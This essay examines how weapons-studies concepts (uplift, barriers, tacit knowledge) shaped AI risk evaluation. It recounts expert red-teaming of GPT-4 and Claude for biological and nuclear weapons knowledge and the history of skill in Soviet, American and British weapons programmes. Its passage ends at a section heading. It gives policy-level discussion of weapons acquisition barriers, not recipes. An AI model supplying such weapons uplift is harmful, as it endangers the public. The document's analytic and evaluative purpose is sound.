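# Uplift, Barriers and Tacit Knowledge: Biosecurity Concepts in AI Risk Assessment

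## How weapons specialists came to test AI models

Uplift, barriers and tacit knowledge are three concepts from the study of weapons. Since 2023, AI companies, outside evaluators and lawmakers have used them to judge how dangerous an AI model is. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a tool than without it. The baseline is the situation without the tool, which in AI studies usually means internet access alone. A barrier is anything that makes a stage of getting or using a weapon hard to complete: materials, money, skill, organisation or law. Tacit knowledge, unlike the explicit knowledge found in textbooks, has not been put into words and perhaps cannot be, so people learn it by practice or from each other.

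These ideas reached AI through two related fields, biosecurity and nonproliferation studies. Biosecurity is the prevention of deliberate harm with biological agents, and the study of that problem. American policy often distinguishes it from biodefense, the work of detecting an attack, responding to it and tracing its source. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific made the same distinction in a 2018 review, which appears in Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*. Nonproliferation studies is research on how nuclear, chemical and biological weapons spread and what hinders them from spreading. The usual official abbreviation for these weapons, together with radiological devices, is CBRN. Specialists in both fields tend to map an acquisition pathway, the sequence of stages from choosing a weapon to using it, and then ask what stops people at each stage.

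A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more of it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, developers often train such models in two stages. They first train the model to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, then adjust it using human ratings so that it tends to give answers people prefer.

Developers don't choose each fact a model learns in the first stage of training, so they have to find out afterwards what it knows. Much of this knowledge is "dual use", meaning that the same explanation of how a virus behaves can help both a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack. Developers therefore borrowed a practice from security work called red teaming, in which experts probe a system for dangerous behaviour before others find it. For most hazards, a company could do some of this with its own staff. Weapons were harder, because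 few people at an AI company in 2022 could have judged whether an answer about a pathogen was dangerous, useless or wrong.

### The weapons section of the GPT-4 system card

OpenAI finished training its model GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the months between, it recruited more than 50 outside experts to test early versions. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage recalled leading the policy teams that started the company's external red teaming and drove its first system cards. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its risks and the tests used to assess them.

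The recruits came from chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education, healthcare and other fields. Murgia (2023) reported in *OpenAI's red team* that each spent between 10 and 40 hours with the model over several months, and that most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. OpenAI conceded that its selection leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and towards risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. OpenAI's list of main fields left out the history and sociology of science, which produced much of the research on tacit knowledge in weapons programmes.

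OpenAI tested whether the model could give "proliferators" the information they needed to develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. It used NATO's definition of proliferation, which covers attempts by states or others to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport or transfer such weapons, their means of delivery and related material. In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Gaulkin (2023) suggested that no Silicon Valley product announcement had cited that definition before.

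NATO's definition fit OpenAI's concerns only loosely from the start. It came from diplomacy between states, refers to the arms-control treaties, and suits a world in which governments build and trade weapons. OpenAI also asked about dispersal, which is a matter of use, and concluded that the model's information would most help individuals and non-state groups without formal scientific training.

OpenAI wrote that successful proliferation depends on a number of "ingredients", of which information is one. An attacker would also need laboratory equipment and dual-use items, which export controls and licensing rules often make difficult to get, so access to GPT-4 was not enough by itself. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington security think tank, told Gaulkin that he was glad OpenAI had made this point, which expresses the idea of barriers in everyday language. However,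 OpenAI did not name practical skill among the ingredients. The passage covers the difficulty of getting information and physical items, but not whether a person with both could make the work succeed.

The testers also compared GPT-4 with search engines on a set of questions they had chosen. They found that research went faster with the model, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a key driver of risk was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information in a form that a non-expert could follow. The comparison follows the logic of uplift, though it doesn't use the word, because it sets performance on a task with a tool against a baseline without it.

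The exercise was weak as a measurement. OpenAI did not report the number of questions or testers, or the average time saved, and Gaulkin noted that nobody had rigorously compared the speed of the two methods. The testers were also specialists, who know what to look for and can recognise a good answer, so the time they saved is a poor guide to what a novice, someone with little or no laboratory training, would gain. OpenAI added that the exercise did not assess how likely anyone was to use the model for a weapon.

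The model also gave many answers that were too vague to use or proposed impractical solutions, and some contained factual errors that could have set an attacker back. Longer answers were more prone to these errors, particularly when testers asked for instructions with many steps. The model failed when asked to design new biochemical substances.

Testers came away with mixed impressions. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spent about 10 hours with the model, wanted to know whether it was much more dangerous than Google, and told Gaulkin that it was not that scary. Two weeks later, Murgia quoted Kahn as surprised by the detail in the model's guide to attacking military computer systems. The remarks concern different subjects and need not conflict, but they show how much the 2023 evidence depended on individual judgement. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge,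 asked whether doing the research was the biggest obstacle to a weapon in the first place. Later research took up that question at length.

### Anthropic and Gryphon Scientific

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went to Gryphon Scientific, a firm that had advised government and industry on biological risk since 2005. Gryphon had also studied the risks of virus research for the US National Institutes of Health. Its founder, Rocco Casagrande, was a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. From February 2023, Gryphon worked with several developers, and Anthropic was the first to ask for red teaming.

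Within weeks, government officials had seen the work. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes Casagrande bringing a small black box onto the White House grounds. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if correctly assembled, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* dates the visit to April 2023. The demonstration alarmed officials. It was strong evidence about information and materials, but gave no evidence about whether someone could assemble the ingredients correctly.

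In July 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that some steps towards biological harm required specialised expertise and knowledge that could not be found "on Google or in textbooks" (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Anthropic and its collaborators had studied whether models could fill in those steps. Amodei said that current models could fill in some of them, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating the trend two or three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards.

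OpenAI had described the danger differently four months earlier, saying that its model shortened the search for facts that were already public. Amodei spoke of knowledge that a search would never turn up, which is close to what weapons scholars call tacit knowledge, though his testimony does not use the term. If a model only saves time, a determined person would have reached the same point somewhat later without it, but a model that supplies knowledge people otherwise get from years of training can bring in people who would never have got there.

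A day after the testimony, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described the testing. Over six months, biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours with a model through a secure interface, without the monitoring that applied to the public version. They first defined what information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the answers would need to be. An attacker would usually have to combine many correct pieces of information, so one alarming answer proved little. A model that is right nine times out of ten at each of ten independent steps gets the whole chain right only about a third of the time.

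In most areas the model produced expert-level knowledge infrequently, but in some it did so often. Larger models did better. Anthropic judged that models without safeguards could help a malicious user work faster than with internet access alone, and do things they otherwise couldn't. It said both effects were probably small but growing fast. It published no figures and withheld the details as too sensitive, so outsiders could not check the judgement.

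The fullest public description of the method is *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande 2023), given at a forum on AI risk that Senator Chuck Schumer convened on 6 December 2023. It describes a rubric of several dozen questions on critical gaps in knowledge, covering the whole technical pathway from choosing an agent to the attack. Gryphon's testers had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked every question at least ten times.

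The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. How much the errors reduce the risk depends on the user. An experienced scientist can throw out the bad answers, and Casagrande thought such a person would gain most on subjects outside scientific training, such as planning the attack itself. Someone with less training would get help on a wider range of subjects but would be worse at spotting the mistakes. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could troubleshoot common problems with that virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. This finding bore most directly on tacit knowledge, because troubleshooting is where laboratory experience counts most, but it rested on one expert's reading of the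 models' written answers.

To look at the trend, Gryphon worked with the developers to put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions of the models that stood in for those of several months or a year earlier. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a year earlier the team would probably have called the risk low, and that a year later models that could truly help an attacker might already exist. This was an extrapolation, but it meant that a test result went out of date with the next model, whereas a judgement about what a group can do may hold for years in the study of weapons programmes.

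For a later project with Anthropic, Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts. It asked them to name the most serious ways of misusing biology and the "knowledge barriers" that currently prevented such misuse, which a future model might help someone overcome. The phrase comes almost unchanged from the older vocabulary of nonproliferation, where knowledge is one barrier among several, alongside materials, money, organisation and law. The workshops were about language models, so they kept to the barriers that text could lower.

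### What each side lacked

AI companies were short of people who could judge the models' answers and of safe ways to handle the results, since a good test of dangerous knowledge has to include some of it. Anthropic wanted trusted outside bodies to run such tests, and Amodei thought it natural for government and other third parties to take the lead.

The weapons specialists had little experience with language models. Anthropic reported that its experts had to learn how to converse with one. OpenAI excluded the raw version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to follow instructions, from its analysis because its experts had struggled to use it. Casagrande suspected that inexperience with chatbots had also held back participants in a planning exercise that the research organisation RAND ran with Gryphon that year.

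Neither side had run a proper experiment. Casagrande called it a major shortcoming that nobody had done a large enough study to show how much models helped compared with ordinary information technology. Anthropic listed a comparison with search engines among the experiments it still wanted to do. All of the 2023 testing was done on computers, and nobody had tested a novice in a wet lab, a laboratory where people do biological work by hand.

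A fairly small group of people and organisations brought the two fields together. At OpenAI, Sarah Shoker was credited with the nonproliferation testing of GPT-4 and, according to Lawfare's *Sarah Shoker*, led the company's Geopolitics Team. Casagrande's firm presented itself to a US intelligence research agency as a recognised authority on the threats from language models, according to the slides for *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Rush, 2023). RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio became regular evaluators. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, convened an international forum on AI and biology. Its working groups included people from DNA synthesis screening and laboratory automation, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Others moved into AI evaluation on their own, including Turner, who had spent about 15 years in and around biodefense (*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World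 Risk*, 2026).

Government did not take the lead that Amodei had hoped for. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, and at times after that it had nobody working only on that issue. By mid-2026 OpenAI was briefing the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risk. Companies now had some of the expertise they had sought from outsiders in 2022.

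### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, raised concerns about AI and biology in Senate testimony. OpenAI released GPT-4 with its system card.
- April 2023: Casagrande took the box of test tubes to the White House.
- July 2023: Seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers, including biological ones. Amodei testified, and Anthropic described its 150 hours of expert testing.
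- December 2023: Casagrande described Gryphon's method to the Senate forum.
- April 2024: Deloitte bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets.
- October 2024: A committee of the US National Academies met to gather evidence for a study of AI and biosecurity, as the agenda of National Academies' *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2024) records.
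- July 2025: OpenAI, which had found its models close to its own "high" level of biological capability, hosted more than 50 government experts in San Francisco.
- April 2026: SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. The model beat every human expert's score on its written tests of biological knowledge, three years after GPT-4's vague and error-prone answers.
- September 2026: Anthropic reported that it had blocked biological research that could have aided weapons development. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks had reviewed the report beforehand, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.
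- October 2026: President Trump and AI company leaders signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers biosecurity among other risks. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argued that governments should agree in advance what to do if AI substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous biological work requires.
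- November 2026: Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined a 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices and traced part of the models' poor showing to wrong advice. The same month OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Its system card gives biology pages 7 to 22, by the count of Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*; in 2023 all weapons together had taken up two or three.

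## Tacit knowledge in the history of weapons programmes

In 2023, Amodei told senators that some steps towards biological harm required knowledge not found in textbooks. Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain who turned to philosophy, had described this kind of knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He summarised the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but few could write a description that would let a stranger do it.

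Polanyi's concept of tacit knowledge was also, from the start, partly a political argument about who should control research. *The Less Apparent Component* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal on intelligence, traces the concept to Polanyi's fear that states were destroying the freedom of science. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were the worst cases, but followers of the physicist J.D. Bernal in Britain also wanted the government to plan research. If the skill of doing science is so personal that a state can never possess it, then only working scientists can manage science.

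### From Polanyi to Collins

In the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge by following British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. All of them had access to written descriptions, but Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no team had succeeded from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had built a working laser. Contact with a go-between who had never built one did not help, and some teams failed even with a good teacher.

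In a later case, Soviet physicists reported such high values for the quality of sapphire crystals that Western colleagues suspected them of making up the results. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the physicists visited a British laboratory and showed how they had done it. The crystal hangs from a greased thread during the measurement, and the Soviet team had used grease from human skin where others used animal fat. The British needed about another year to get the same values. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, retold the story in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. She thinks the visit mattered partly because it proved that the result was possible, which gave the British a reason to keep trying.

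The choice of grease would have fitted into one sentence of a published paper, but the right amount, which was judged by feel, would not. Collins's later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but people keep it secret or don't realise that the reader lacks it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, in trained hands and senses. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person picks it up only by spending time among its members.

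Everyday examples illustrate the three kinds of tacit knowledge. A family recipe may leave out a resting time for the dough because everyone at home knows about it. That knowledge is relational, and one more line in the recipe would pass it on. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is somatic. In their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that few riders can explain how they do it, and that nobody teaches a child with a long list of instructions. Physicists can write down the mechanics of balance, but a beginner can't apply the equations while trying to stay upright. Knowing how to ride in city traffic is collective, because it depends on local habits that differ between cities, such as what a driver's glance means and who gives way to whom.

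Most real tasks mix the three kinds of tacit knowledge, so it helps to ask what would have solved the problem. Iran's engineers once lost many of the centrifuges they were building to enrich uranium, and at first did not know why. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that technicians had assembled the centrifuges with bare hands, and traces of sweat had unbalanced the rotors. The engineers worked this out by trial and error, which probably took some weeks. Carrigan presents the case as evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, but in Collins's terms the missing knowledge was only relational, and a better manual would have prevented the losses.

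### Whether nuclear weapons could be "uninvented"

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, both at the University of Edinburgh, brought the concept into the study of weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". The common view in the early 1990s was that this was impossible because the knowledge would always exist. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that this holds only for explicit knowledge, which can survive in widely copied documents, while a skill lasts only as long as people practise it and train successors. If weapons design depends on such skill, and if all design stopped for long enough (they suggested two generations), the skill could die out. A later government could still build the weapons, but it would have to reinvent much of the work.

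MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the book version of the argument, sets out the evidence at length, beginning with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Leading physicists had expected bomb design to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner warned Edward Teller against joining the laboratory because he thought the rest would be obvious once it had enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes). In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan called for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

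Much of the unexpected work was practical. The physicists had the basic idea of the bomb by early 1943 and spent the next two years learning to make, shape and time things that nobody had made before. However, some of the knowledge they lacked was explicit, either ordinary metallurgy and engineering or facts about new materials that could be written down once measured. MacKenzie concedes that the existing histories can't fully separate tacit from explicit knowledge, because their writers had not been asking that question.

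MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. By the late 1980s the designers had programs of up to a million lines and the fastest computers in the world. They still insisted that the programs were approximations, and called a prediction of explosive power "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the measured value. They also relied on what they called judgment, a feel for when to trust the program. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and the United States had only about fifty good designers. One of them tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up.

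These witnesses had a reason to stress tacit knowledge, because their laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests and could argue that people learn some skills only through testing. MacKenzie replies that the minority of staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The laboratories' computer specialists did not claim that their programs were enough either, though they had most to gain from saying so. The three-year test moratorium that began in 1958 gives some further support for MacKenzie's view. Staff recalled that people came to trust their calculations more during the moratorium, as senior colleagues left. A later test showed that the laboratory had badly underestimated how ageing affected its weapons.

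The spread of nuclear weapons provides a different kind of evidence. If documents were enough to build a bomb, later programmes should have been much faster than the first, especially those that set out to copy it.

| Programme | Start | First test | Contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
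| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No sign of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No sign of it |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. When Yuli Khariton, who led the team, asked for 70 people for the first design centre, officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later wrote that his colleagues had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

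Britain had documents, and more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They helped compile a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work done there. But they had not worked in every part of the laboratory, and knowing what the finished bomb should look like did not tell them how to make it. Planners first expected post-war atomic research to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 it had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The British bomb also differed from the one they had meant to copy. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still took several years to master a key part of it.

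These durations are a poor measure of skill, though, because every national programme also had to produce its own fissile material, usually a far larger job than design. MacKenzie accepts that they cannot show how many months design takes. Some of the record also counts against a strong version of the argument. As far as anyone knows, every country's first test succeeded. The best-known failures were the first two tests by Livermore, the second American laboratory, in 1953. Livermore had full access to the Los Alamos documents, but it had deliberately tried something new, so the failures reflect ambition as well as inexperience.

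Hydrogen bombs fit the argument less well. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen test. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to matter more for building a first atomic bomb than for moving on to a hydrogen bomb.

MacKenzie and Spinardi listed three further reasons for caution. Everyone now knows that the bomb is possible, which encourages people to persist. Some of the necessary skills also exist in civil nuclear power and conventional military engineering. And every well-documented programme aimed to build a sophisticated arsenal, so we cannot tell from them how hard it would be to make one crude weapon from stolen material. They concluded only that the need for tacit knowledge would slow the rebuilding of an arsenal after a long gap, enough that other countries might notice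 in time.

### Slowing a programme or stopping it

Dennis accepted most of this evidence and concluded more bluntly that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a determined state. He called it a "show slower" because it makes early failures more likely, raises costs and adds time. The delay alone is valuable to an intelligence agency because it gives diplomacy and sanctions a chance to work. He and the Edinburgh sociologists hardly differ on this point, although the sociologists' word "uninvention" suggests a much larger claim.

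More importantly, he adds that tacit knowledge changes over time. When biologists first adopted PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and now a user needs only training on the machine. The same happened with particle accelerators. In the 1930s other laboratories could build one only with the help of someone trained at Berkeley, and today factories buy them. Sociologists call this process black-boxing. Through it, a task can stop requiring a rare skill even though nobody has put that skill into words.

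MacKenzie anticipated this objection and used Iraq to test it. From the mid-1970s Iraq had money, a large trained workforce, a thorough collection of the open literature and many imported machines. By 1991 it still had no bomb, and its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people. But Israel had bombed a reactor that may have been meant to supply plutonium for the programme, and other governments had intercepted some of Iraq's purchases. Dennis adds that Iraq was relying on a slow uranium enrichment method from the Second World War. Fifteen years of buying equipment did not produce a bomb, but these other obstacles make it unclear how much of the failure came from missing skill.

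The Nth Country Experiment, an American exercise of the 1960s, counts against the idea that even a basic bomb design requires an apprenticeship with experienced designers. According to *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* in Nautilus, three young physicists worked part-time on a design for three years and submitted it in 1967. A weapons designer at Livermore later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". But nobody built the device, so the exercise ended before the stage at which the British and Soviet teams had most of their trouble.

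After 1991, Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their expertise abroad. Carrigan found that this exodus never happened. Successful programmes almost always relied on their own citizens, many of whom had trained in foreign civil laboratories before returning home. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Iran may be a partial exception, since Dennis cites reports from 2011 that it had brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist. If Carrigan is right, Western governments watching for scientists leaving Russia should have paid more attention to the students going there.

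In *Repairing Credibility* (2012), Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke studied how the American nuclear weapons laboratories tried to keep their knowledge credible after the United States stopped full tests in 1992. Their work complicates the uninvention argument, which is based on a hypothetical gap of two generations with no designers, because these laboratories still hire staff, run calculations and inspect old warheads. Their staff may lose some skills and gain others, and without a test it is hard to know whether the new judgment is as good as the old. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, alongside its materials, institutions and public meaning.

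### From nuclear weapons to biology

Nuclear weapons policy concentrates on materials, because nobody can make a bomb without uranium or plutonium. Biology has no such choke point, since medicine and industry use the same equipment and organisms. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in the Hear This Idea interview that officials had still applied nuclear thinking to biology, concluding that the weapons were easy to make because the materials were easy to get. She traced this view to American intelligence statements of the mid-1980s. In her account, the main barrier is knowledge, and it is higher in biology because living organisms react to small differences in handling and surroundings, and experience with one organism carries over poorly to another.

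Kathleen Vogel, who worked with her on an oral history of the Soviet and American programmes, studied how such knowledge works in ordinary science. One of Vogel's cases was a New York laboratory that synthesised poliovirus in 2002, which many people took as a sign that making viruses had become easy. Vogel found, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounted in the same interview, that much of the work depended on one preparatory step that universities teach openly, and that some members of the laboratory were much better at it than others. A visiting researcher from Belgium learned the step in about a year but could not repeat it after returning home.

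The story, usually told as an example of tacit knowledge, fits Collins's categories only in part. The success in New York showed that the visitor had acquired the skill. The setting had changed, and the scientists could only guess which local condition mattered. Even the New York laboratory sometimes failed for reasons its own scientists didn't know. Nobody had the missing knowledge, so no teacher could have passed it on.

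In the International Security article *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that such intangible factors constrain small programmes as much as large ones, and that secret programmes suffer more because secrecy restricts the sharing of knowledge. According to the publisher's summary of her 2014 book, also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, developing these weapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves the expected results, however much a state invests. The book compares conditions inside a programme, such as how managers organise the work and whether colleagues trust one another, with conditions outside it, such as foreign help and political support.

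She divides tacit knowledge according to who holds it. Personal knowledge belongs to an individual, who may not be aware of having it. Communal knowledge arises in a team that works together, and no single member has all of it, so it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisational knowledge lies in the habits and structure of an institution. In a restaurant kitchen, a cook's knife work is personal, the timing between the cooks is communal, and the head chef's routine of tasting every sauce before it goes out is organisational. A rival restaurant that hired the best cook would gain only that cook's personal knowledge.

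These kinds do not match Collins's. A whole society shares his collective knowledge, such as how to behave in traffic, while her communal knowledge may belong to six people in one building. Some communal knowledge may also be ordinary knowledge spread across several people, which the team could write down. However, classifying knowledge by who holds it is more useful for policy, because it predicts what happens when people move.

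After 1991, Western governments paid many former Soviet weapons scientists to stay in their old institutes, often working on the same organisms as before, so that they would not take their skills abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought this sensible, but her interviews changed her mind about the institutes where the important knowledge was communal. There, keeping a team together on familiar work preserved the ability that the aid was supposed to make harmless.

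The interviews also gave estimates of how long this learning took. At Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, leading virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with trainers from an older facility. American veterans said it took them about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough. These estimates rest on memory, and nobody can check what the speakers meant by "well enough". In both accounts, though, eminent civilian scientists were beginners when they entered a weapons programme.

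### Stepnogorsk

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main case is the transfer of anthrax weapon production from the institute in Russia that designed the weapon to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. The plant's staff worked for a state programme and had samples, extensive written protocols and the institute's full cooperation, but they could not make the weapon from the documents. She has since used the case against claims about AI too, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*.

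The gaps closed only when a team from the Russian institute came to Stepnogorsk and worked beside the plant's staff. The staff then needed another three years of experiments to adapt the process to their equipment, expertise and local conditions before the plant was ready to produce. The whole transfer took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. She reports that moving the Soviet smallpox weapon into production also depended on visits from its designers.

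Stepnogorsk closely parallels the British atomic bomb. In both cases the recipients had good documents and personal help, needed five years, and built something that differed from the original. Stepnogorsk is the clearer case in one respect, because secrecy between countries played no part and the designers wanted the plant to succeed.

Still, the five-year delay had more than one cause. By her account, three of those years came after the visitors had arrived, so most of the delay went into fitting the process to a new place. That strongly supports her point that a protocol is never universal. It is weaker support for the idea that the main obstacle was skill that the designers had and the plant lacked, because the designers had no experience of that plant either. The Soviet system also added delays. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), discussing the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*,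 mention rigid planning, shortages, political interference and an emphasis on correct procedure that led some people to fake results.

The case is also hard to apply to anyone other than a state. A small group would not need to meet an industrial specification, as Stepnogorsk was trying to do, but it would also lack samples and protocols from a working programme, and visiting experts. Stepnogorsk did succeed in the end, and Eden and colleagues cite a report that the Soviet Union, despite its inefficiency, produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. That agrees with Dennis's view that the need for tacit knowledge slows a state down.

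### The dispute over de-skilling before AI

De-skilling is the claim that a technology lets less skilled people do what once took experts. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, people have made this claim about each new biological technology since the 1980s, including DNA synthesis and gene editing. The history of PCR shows that it is sometimes true. She replies that making one technique easier does not make the other skills in a weapons programme any easier.

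CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, appeared in 2012 as she was finishing the book. In her introduction to the roundtable, Lynn Eden of Stanford University asked whether the book's argument would still hold. Eden did not answer, but she proposed asking which management, equipment and skills the new tool requires, which it makes unnecessary, and exactly when tacit knowledge comes into play. This is better than asking whether biology in general has become easier, because a tool can remove the need for skill at one step but not at the next.

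James Revill and Catherine Jefferson took a middle position in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (2014), arguing that information technology could erode part of the barrier. Collins's categories help to show which part. A video can convey details that the writer of a protocol never thought to mention, and a beginner can ask about them on an online forum. A video can also show what skilled manual work looks like, but neither videos nor forums can give a beginner that skill or replace years spent in a working team.

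Jefferson made a different criticism with Claire Marris and Filippa Lentzos in *Negotiating the Dynamics of Uncomfortable Knowledge* (2014), a paper on synthetic biology, which aims to make living things as easy to design as machines. They argued that institutions ignore research on tacit knowledge when it threatens their aims and rediscover it when it helps. Promoters of synthetic biology gain from saying that it will make biology easy to engineer, but when asked about misuse, they can point out how much skill the work still takes. Organisations that manage biosecurity risks have a reason to overlook this difficulty, since their work depends on the threat being serious.

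The dispute over H5N1 bird flu research shows how much could depend on the concept of tacit knowledge. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, sought to publish experiments in which altered H5N1 viruses had spread between ferrets. That December an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the details of the methods. The board changed its position in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

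Supporters of publication used tacit knowledge to argue that if a methods section cannot teach an outsider to do the work, removing it protects very little and considerably hinders other scientists. This argument assumes a reader without training. A trained virologist already has the practical skills, and a paper may supply exactly the details they are missing. Research on tacit knowledge therefore supports publication much more strongly when the concern is misuse by novices than when it is misuse by experts.

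Polanyi used the idea of tacit knowledge to argue against state planning, weapons designers used it against a test ban, and virologists used it against censorship. These uses do not make the idea false, but testimony for it is most credible when it goes against the witness's own interest. Laboratory staff who favoured a test ban therefore gave MacKenzie and Spinardi stronger evidence than those who opposed it.

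### Secrecy and selection in the historical record

Few biological weapons programmes are known. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's count, only the Soviet Union and the United States developed biological weapons, both with limited success, and the other programmes never got past research and development. The group is too small to estimate a failure rate with much confidence, especially since the programmes had different aims and budgets. The cases are also old. The American programme ended in 1969 and the Soviet one in the early 1990s, before much of the black-boxing that Dennis describes had reached ordinary laboratories.

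Secrecy distorts the sample of known programmes in ways that are hard to correct. Historians learn about a programme when it collapses, when inspectors arrive or when a participant talks. A small programme that learned quickly and stayed hidden would be missing from the record, which makes weapons look harder to build than they are. The record would also omit a group that gave up after a month of failed experiments, and this has the opposite effect. Nobody knows which effect is larger. MacKenzie had the same problem with the nuclear cases, since every programme after China's was covert and the reports of foreign help are mostly uncertain.

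Interviews fill some of the gaps but have their own problems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could produce an anthrax weapon, and the scientist said that of course they could. She then asked the scientist to describe the process from beginning to end. At each stage the scientist thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and by the end had decided that it was not so simple. Veterans of the American programme also said yes at first and then changed their minds in the same way. This is what one would expect if experts overlook their own skill, and it is good evidence that quick expert opinions are unreliable. But asking someone to go through every stage also invites them to think of difficulties, so the second answer is not necessarily right.

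The historical cases show most convincingly that written instructions alone were not enough, even for well-funded and motivated professionals. They also show that states with time and money could rebuild the missing skills, but there is no reliable estimate of how long this takes. The cases provide little evidence about novices, because almost everyone involved was already a trained scientist or engineer. They also allow a comparison of only two kinds of help, documents and visiting experts, because no programme had an adviser that could answer any question at any hour but could not see the bench or touch the equipment.

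## Barriers along the path to a weapon

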